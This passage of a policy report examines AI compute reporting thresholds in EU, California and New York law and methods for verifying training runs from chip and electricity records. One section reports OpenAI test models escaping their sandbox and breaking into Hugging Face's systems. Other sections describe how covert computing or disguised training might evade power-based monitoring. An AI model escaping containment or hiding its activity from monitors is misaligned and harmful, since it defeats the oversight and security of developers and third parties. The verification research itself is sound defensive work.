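Ordinary uncertainty about utilisation cannot explain a fourfold error, because Epoch AI's usual range of 30% to 50% spans less than a factor of two. Outsiders misjudged how large Anthropic's models were and how much text they were trained on, whereas Bitcoin researchers knew how much computation miners were doing. The better comparison is with Digiconomist's revenue-based figure for January 2018, although Bevand could find that error using public data and nobody outside Anthropic could check the size of Opus in the same way.

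### Why company totals do not fix one run

Companies have released more about their total computing capacity than about individual training runs. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Assuming a mix of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 400,000 a year earlier.

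Spending provides a check on these figures. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 bill for rented computing at $16 billion. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would pay for about 900,000 H100-equivalents all year, which is within about 15% of 1.05 million, the average of 400,000 and 1.7 million. But the $2 price may be wrong. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another. Ignoring the second site, that would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

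Anthropic's total is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates a million or more H100-equivalents. Anthropic's reported spending on computing was about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was due to double in the second. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a growth rate of fourfold a year. Anthropic's securities filing in November added about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune.

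Outsiders can't work out the size of a single training run from any of these numbers, because a run is such a small part of them. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which a million H100s could complete in three days. At $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, less than 5% of what Anthropic was spending per quarter at the start of 2026. Runs of 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would both be consistent with the same accounts.

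A breakdown by use would help more, and Anthropic has begun to publish one. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced three measures, including how the company divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for research and development, and work led by AI took about 12%.

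Those shares cover a single week, and converting them to FLOP requires the total compute. They are also broken down by purpose and by who led the work, so they don't separate the training of one model from experiments and failed attempts. Even a complete figure for research and development would only set an upper limit on the final run, which took less than a quarter of such spending in Ostrovsky's data. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these. The evaluators could check the 10²⁶ statement if Anthropic showed them the logs of each run.

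A company's total chip count is more useful for small developers, because a run cannot use more chips than the developer has. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly has about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. If all of them were as fast as an H100, 100 days at 40% utilisation would give at most 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a regulator could not rule out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP from the total alone. A developer with only 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a regulator could reasonably leave it off the list.

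## What must a compute reporting threshold specify?

Laws that impose duties based on training compute rely on developers to count it, because only developers have the logs. Such a law must specify which operations count, how accurate the total must be, when the developer must report it and who can check it. As of late 2026, existing laws specify only some of these things.

### The rules in late 2026

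The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more compute than that. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

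Developers of general-purpose models must also record the compute and the known or estimated energy used. The Commission can ask for these records and evaluate models itself. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a developer is covered once it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing, and counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

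Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of using their models internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

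The transparency report does not have to include the model's training compute. If a developer releases a model without a report, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or trained the model with too little compute to need one, such as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, and the act takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

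President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No federal rule now appears to impose duties based on training compute, and in November 2026 California's governor described the federal approach as voluntary.

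| Rule | Who is covered | What counts | When the developer reports | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will | European Commission |
| California SB 53, 10²⁶ | Developers that train such a model, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The original run and the developer's later training of the model | Transparency report at release; serious incidents usually within 15 days | Attorney general |
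| New York RAISE Act, 10²⁶, from January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Close to California's rule | Incidents within 72 hours | New state office and attorney general |
| US executive order, 10²⁶, revoked | Companies training or planning such a model | Pretraining and post-training | During planning and training | Department of Commerce |

### How the European Commission tells developers to count

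The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed counting rules. A developer can count either operations or hardware, as outsiders do, but using actual values. It can also use another method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

That margin is much narrower than the factor of three Epoch AI allows for its best outside estimates, but it still matters near the threshold. If a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the EU threshold. The developer also judges its own accuracy, so one that prefers to stay below the threshold has some room to choose favourable assumptions.

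Under the guidelines, the developer should estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. The total must include computing that adds to the model's abilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by other AI models). Safety tests on a finished model don't count. If the same developer trains the model further later on, the Commission treats that training as part of the same model's life.

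Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 3 × 10²⁵, three times the EU threshold. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Most leading developers keep their totals secret, so two companies doing identical work on similar models could face limits that differ ninefold.

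### One model with six totals

The choice of what to count can put a model above or below a threshold even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a developer used the following amounts of compute on one model.

| Stage | Compute, FLOP | Running total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| RL and other post-training before release | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| A large update six months after release | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
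| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 × 10²⁶ |
| Building and running reward models | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
| Training a larger model that taught this one | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.15 × 10²⁶ |

California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. That adds up to 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. The law does not mention synthetic data, but its list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that the compute used to generate synthetic data counts too. If it did, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

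The same problem arises in the EU for a model a tenth of this size. The Commission does count synthetic data, so the total at release would be 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under 10²⁵. The update six months later would take it to 1.07 × 10²⁵. Whether the developer should have notified the Commission before release depends on whether it had already planned the update.

The next row of the example covers reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL. The developer may need millions of sample answers to train them. An essay Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind argues that existing rules miss this compute entirely. The last row covers distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI notes that current policies usually count only the smaller model's own training.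 The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered distilled models separately if distilling them from a frontier model cost more than $5 million in compute.

Counting more stages makes the total harder to calculate. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so Microsoft would have needed OpenAI's figures, or an estimate, to count that compute.

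Even the word "operation" needs a definition. If the developer in the example counted each combined multiplication and addition as one operation instead of two, its total would fall from 1.07 × 10²⁶ to about 5.4 × 10²⁵. SB 53 does not specify which way to count. Cambridge's two Bitcoin totals similarly differed in how they treated facility overhead.

### Does training compute still track ability?

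All of these problems can be solved. A more detailed rule could settle what counts, and developers could keep logs. But the threshold would still be a poor one if training compute were a poor guide to a model's abilities.

Epoch AI argues in an essay that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's capability. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pretraining fairly reliably made a model more capable. Reinforcement learning has since become a second way to improve models, probably with more improvement per FLOP. OpenAI's o1, which works through problems at length before answering, scored 77% on a test of hard science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute,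 and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, or how much compute the extra training took. Also, o1 uses more compute on each answer, so part of its improvement comes from compute used after training, which no threshold counts. The evidence from DeepSeek is more direct. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

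A simple total treats all these operations alike. If RL continues to be more productive per FLOP, a developer could stay well below a threshold and still produce a model of the kind the lawmakers wanted to cover. It is far from certain that RL will keep this advantage. Epoch AI estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate an RL stage that used 10% as much compute as pretraining would catch up within about half a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the developer's total compute. RL would also make up a large part of any count that included it, and nobody has shown publicly that it remains as productive at that scale.

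Limiting pretraining alone would make the problem worse. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which is harder to do safely, and would give them time to look for better training methods.

Some abilities come from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, surrounds a Claude model with software that lets it use files and other tools. This makes the model much better at programming without changing its training compute.

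### How many models will cross each threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers spend more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030, it projected 235, with a range of 61 to 528.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used the same database but a different method. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed what share would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Their central estimates for the end of 2028 were 81 models above 10²⁶ (90% range 45 to 148) and 165 above 10²⁵ (90% range 103 to 306).

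Neither projection gives the number of models a particular law will cover. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one model, but a law might count each version separately. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's count would exclude models available only in China but could rise if companies modify other firms' models. Both projections are also based on outside estimates of compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that at least one leading developer has fewer models above 10²⁶ than the trend implied. Nobody outside the companies can say how many models are above 10²⁶ today.

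Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be easier for a regulator to plan for. But a developer could not apply the rule without knowing the size of the largest run, which its competitors keep secret. If one company had secretly trained a much larger model, everyone else would set the threshold too low.

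When California reviews the law, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A fixed compute threshold does well on the first two criteria. A moving threshold does worse on both, and outsiders cannot verify whether a developer meets either one without more disclosure.

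### Anthropic's proposal and the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has wanted the threshold for large developers' models lowered to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's report on a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish argues that better algorithms now produce leading models with less compute, so the higher threshold misses some of them.

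Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, would only about double the number of models above it at the end of 2028, by Kumar and Manning's central estimates. Epoch AI concluded that, as the number of models above 10²⁶ grows, regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold. But the burden on a regulator also depends on the number of companies, and a threshold that applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue would cover few companies, however many models they released.

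A lower threshold would also go out of date. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress. Efficiency may now be improving faster, in which case the cut would offset less than two years.

McCandlish wrote that relying on the higher threshold, 10²⁶, had left an incident at OpenAI outside the rules, and credited the point to California's own review of its law, SB 53. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, counts two models, while KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a report of three. SB 53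 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, but the company disclosed it voluntarily.

The law missed the incident, but public evidence does not establish that the compute threshold was the reason. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the models. If it was less than 10²⁶ FLOP, McCandlish's explanation is right. But SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and no one has reported either from the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the models had been trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in to the state.

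OpenAI's request to California suggests that the definition of an incident was at least part of the problem. The company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Neither change concerns the amount of compute. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also had a 10²⁶ threshold, so his complaint is presumably not about the threshold. Lowering the threshold without widening the definition would probably not have made OpenAI report the break-in.

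### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply to criticism of the measure by saying that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are. Epoch AI accepts this even though it criticises the measure. A developer decides before training begins roughly how much compute to use, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the figure is roughly comparable across companies. The most capable models will probably still come from the developers that spend the most.

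No test of abilities can do the same job. The Hugging Face models did their damage during testing, so a rule triggered only by a bad test result would have come too late.

A first filter can include harmless models, since a regulator can release them after a closer look. Missing a dangerous one is more serious. The EU's rule allows both kinds of mistake to be corrected, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's law has no such exception, so it does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever its capabilities. The choice of number therefore matters much more in California than in the EU.

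Disclosure can correct a wrong count. A regulator that defined an operation and required developers to list each stage of training could settle every row of the invented example, especially if someone other than the developer had records to compare. But if Anthropic published exact totals for all its models, and one of the best had taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, California would have an exact count and still no authority over that model. Bitcoin's electricity use per transaction was also a correct figure but a poor guide.

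Better counting will therefore not answer Anthropic's objection to the 10²⁶ threshold. California could lower the number, add other tests or regulate companies instead of models. The recommendations in the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lean towards the last two. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its successors. Independent testers working inside a company during training could also check its compute count, although the announcement does not propose that.

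Changing the threshold will take a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but the legislature replaced that power with a yearly report, according to a California Assembly analysis. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

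## Can chip and electricity records verify training runs?

Developers count their own training compute, so a regulator or rival government checking the count would need evidence from another source. Chip and electricity records are the obvious candidates because both helped researchers estimate Bitcoin mining. They can put an upper limit on how much training a site could have done and help find large undeclared sites, but they cannot show the size of a particular run. Most methods that could do that are still in development.

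Verification aims to establish that developers' declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, for example if a run reported as 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was no larger. The declarations are complete if they leave out nothing relevant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an undeclared run could take place at a known data centre or at one nobody has reported, so a verifier has to look for both. AI has no equivalent of Bitcoin's total hashrate that a verifier could use to estimate how much the declarations leave out.

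### Converting electricity into compute

Utilities already meter large sites, so electricity is one of the easiest records to obtain. Converting it into compute requires the chips' speed, their utilisation and the power each one draws:

electricity = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × power per chip

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 running heavy jobs draws about 1.6 kW at the meter, including its share of the server and cooling. The chip and its share of the server are rated at about 1.28 kW. Heavy jobs draw about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling. The same method gives about 0.94 kW per H100-equivalent for one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers.

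At 25% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million H100-hours, or 180 GWh at 1.6 kW per H100. At 50% utilisation on the newer chips, it takes 56 million H100-equivalent-hours and 53 GWh. The high figure is 3.4 times the low one. Parshall's cooling allowance suits small sites with ordinary air conditioning. With the 14.5% overhead that Berkeley assumes for AI data centres, the range would fall to about 38 to 129 GWh, with the same ratio between high and low.

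A verifier would reverse the calculation and estimate compute from electricity use. If a site had used 100 GWh for training, Parshall's power figures would put the compute between 5.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the verifier could not tell from the meter whether the run had crossed a threshold of 10²⁶. If the verifier also knew the type of chip, only utilisation would be uncertain, and the range would narrow to a factor of two. Bitcoin researchers had the easier task of estimating electricity use from a known hashrate.

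Electricity records are more useful for ruling sites out than for confirming a training run. A site that draws 1 MW all year, the minimum size in EIA's proposed survey, uses 8.8 GWh. By Parshall's figures, it would need at least six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with low overhead and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, it would need about two years. A 100 MW site uses 876 GWh a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 6% to 21% of that, so the site's annual electricity use would be consistent with several such runs or with none.

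### How much computing could a meter miss?

A verifier who knows what work a site has declared could look for electricity use that this work does not explain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computing even a perfect meter could miss.

The energy a chip uses per operation is not fixed. Measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Within a single 16-bit format, energy use still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the values the chip was processing. The chip's idle power also varied. A verifier therefore has to accept a range of readings as consistent with any declared job, and extra work could fit inside that range.

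They expressed the work that the meter could miss as a share of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on the declared kind of work. In the worst case, that share was 116%. It can exceed 100% because chips do less precise operations faster. The worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once, but even a schedule they constructed to hide work hid at least 41%. When they let the verifier make other checks, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, the share fell to 5.9%.

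If the 5.9% share also applied to H100s, an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP could fit within a year's work at a site with about 54,000 of them. In the worst case, about 2,800 chips would be enough. These shares come from readings by the energy counters built into A100s, so a meter on a whole building might do better or worse.

### Recognising training by its power draw

The same researchers got more encouraging results when they asked only whether a site was training a model. In a large training run, the chips compute together, exchange their results and start again, typically about once a second. Power use rises and falls with that cycle. Inference responds to a changing stream of requests and has no steady rhythm.

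*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that uses a technique from sonar to find this rhythm and follow it as it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated five-minute power recordings, when the operator made no attempt to hide, the software detected at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of recordings without one. At that rate, a site that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to judge periods longer than five minutes.

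They also tried eight ways of disguising training. Only one often defeated the software, and over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute. A cheater would probably still be caught if real data centres behave like the simulated ones, but nobody has yet tested the software on measurements from a real facility. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set it off.

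The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. According to Parshall, about 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters that record use every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too slow. Verifiers would have to install their own meters, though Kimpson and colleagues expect they could add one to an existing data centre, for example by clamping it to a power cable.

Recognising training could expose a site that falsely claims to do only inference. But a developer that declared a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and carried on to 2 × 10²⁶ would produce the same pattern for longer, so the verifier would need other evidence to work out the total.

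Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested giving an inspector temporary access to a site to check the code running an approved job and record its power draw. Later readings that differed too much from the recording would prompt another inspection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the idea on one Nvidia H200 and reported finding no earlier experiment of this kind using sensors outside the chip. The check is only as reliable as the original recordings, and the inspector would need new ones whenever the operator changed its software substantially.

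### Mines that become AI data centres

A site's past electricity use can also mislead a verifier, because some Bitcoin miners are converting their sites to AI. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* estimates that listed mining companies shed 56 EH/s in the first half of 2026, 15% of their hashrate, and redirected much of the power to AI. At an efficiency of 20 J/TH, 56 EH/s uses about 1.1 GW, enough for roughly 700,000 H100s if all of it went to AI.

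Miners have a large incentive to switch to AI. By the newsletter's estimates, renting out AI chips brings in a median of about $941 per megawatt-hour, compared with $179 for mining with one of the newest machines. A utility would record a large, steady load before and after the switch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of whether governments could enforce an international AI agreement, includes the 137 American mining sites identified by EIA among the loads that resemble AI data centres.

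A cryptocurrency mine can prove its computing work more easily than an AI developer can prove a training run. Scher and Thiergart note that a site that claims to be mining can show hashes that nobody could have found without doing the corresponding amount of computing. At 20 J/TH, a 100 MW mine should produce 5 EH/s. If it could prove only 4 EH/s, either 20 MW was going somewhere else or its machines averaged 25 J/TH, and an inspector could examine the machines to find out which.

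### Tracking the chips

Training requires chips as well as electricity, and a verifier who could account for every advanced chip would have most of what is needed to show that no training run is missing from the record. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 H100s, a million H100s could do 34 such runs at once.

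The 15% appears to come from an earlier, smaller world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives that share for 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, when the world had roughly 15 million. The same sites would hold about 12% of 20.2 million, although the database may have grown since. Epoch AI used news, satellite images and its own earlier research to look only for very large sites, so most of the remaining chips are in places it did not look for and are not necessarily hidden.

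Epoch AI inferred many of the "traced" chips' owners from company statements and analysts' estimates, and nobody followed individual chips to their buyers. A 2% error in the 15.7 million figure would be about 310,000 chips, more than ten times the number in the example run.

Errors of that size mattered much less in mining, because Cambridge used sales and import data only to check the age of a fleet whose total hashrate it already knew. A verifier looking for undeclared training needs to find chips missing from the records, so a rough total is not enough.

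A register of individual chips would be better. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and thought governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations within a year. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample of serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so governments could track new chips from production.

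Chips already sold are harder to account for because nobody has kept a central record of where they went. An inspector can confirm that a listed chip is where it should be, but this check won't find unlisted chips. Timing a chip's exchanges with servers around the world could also show its location, but the chip would have to keep a secret key safe from well-funded attackers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is two to four years away.

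### Finding undeclared sites

Without a complete register, verifiers would have to search for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find those above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cite an image classifier that recognised every site above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones can use the same kind as hospitals and hotels.

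A site with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to look for single sites that could cross California's threshold within a few months, but a worse way to enforce the EU's. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers could not rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

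The limit matters because some proposed treaties would cover much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, set thresholds: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
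|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ after pretraining | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

Reaching 10¹⁷ FLOP per second takes about 100 H100s, a hundredth of the size of cluster that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as thresholds fell, the search for hidden sites would fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would remain workable.

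### Looking for small sites in grid data

Parshall asked whether the electricity grid could reveal sites as small as MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. Such a site would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 American homes, so it could not run unnoticed on a household connection. It would also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. A typical business has a load factor (average use divided by peak use) of about 0.5, while a training site's would be close to 1.

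About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. Parshall concludes that inspectors could nearly always pick out a training site that had its own meter.

Grid operators can also compare the power entering a branch of the network with the total on its customers' meters. The two should differ only by a small loss, so a larger gap points to an unmetered load.

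Equipment that shares a meter with a much larger customer would not stand out in this way, so Parshall estimated how many sites inspectors would have to visit at random. The estimate covers only hosts that use at least five times as much power as the equipment, assuming that a smaller host's records would reveal it. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to host 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP finished within two years would need about 130 groups of 16. If inspectors visited 2.3% of the sites over the two years, the chance of missing all 130 groups would be 0.977¹³⁰, or about 5%. That is under 3,000 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

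The estimate is sensitive to the threshold. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. When Parshall also considered larger groups of chips and allowed small groups to be anywhere in the pool of large hosts, the figures rose to about 6,700 visits for 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for 10²⁵.

Parshall's main estimate also assumes that an inspector who visits the right site always recognises what is there. If inspectors recognised it only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. The study leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid, and it assumes that someone else is checking declared data centres. Above all, it assumes that the authorities have honest data from the utilities, which is reasonable for a government searching its own territory, but a foreign government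 would have to trust grid data supplied by the country it suspected.

That last assumption largely explains why Koopmanschap and Barten are far more pessimistic about small sites. They considered how well each kind of evidence identifies a site, including when the other side does not cooperate, and noted that a 100 kW load could belong to any of a great many ordinary businesses. Parshall also includes the daily pattern of use and thousands of inspections. None of them has tested a method on real hidden AI sites, but utilities have considerable experience with other hidden loads.

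### How utilities found hidden mines

In 2018, the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, identified unauthorised home mines by looking for sustained jumps in electricity use, then disconnected or fined customers who had exceeded their connection's capacity. In Russia, a flat that uses more than 30% to 40% of its building's electricity can expect an inspection, according to a report on home mining that Parshall cites. Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.

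In the largest case Parshall describes, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. BC Hydro, the province's utility, compared supply with metered use across about 9,000 measuring devices to find where electricity was disappearing, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling.

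These cases show that utilities can find loads of the right size with less advanced equipment than Kimpson and colleagues propose. But they were easier cases, because BC Hydro was looking for electricity that nobody had paid for, and Chelan County was looking for homes that used far more than normal. A business that pays for all its electricity would show neither sign. No one knows how many sites the utilities missed.

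Electricity data have an advantage over the internet addresses used to make Cambridge's mining map, because operators can choose how they connect to the internet but cannot train a model without power. The address data became unreliable after China's ban on mining gave miners a reason to hide.

### Checking a declared run

Once a developer has declared a run, a verifier can check it by repeating some of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design for this, named after a 2022 language model. It has three parts:

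1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights (the parameters) in its memory, at random times.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages. The verifier checks that the transcript would have produced the weights that the chips recorded.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that inspectors can choose a random sample and developers cannot use unlisted ones.

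Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats random segments. If a tenth of the segments in a transcript were false and the verifier re-ran 30 segments at random, the chance of missing every false one would be about 4%. The check can therefore be strict without much computation, provided that each repeated segment clearly shows whether the transcript is true. That is difficult because the same training code can give slightly different results each time, and the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

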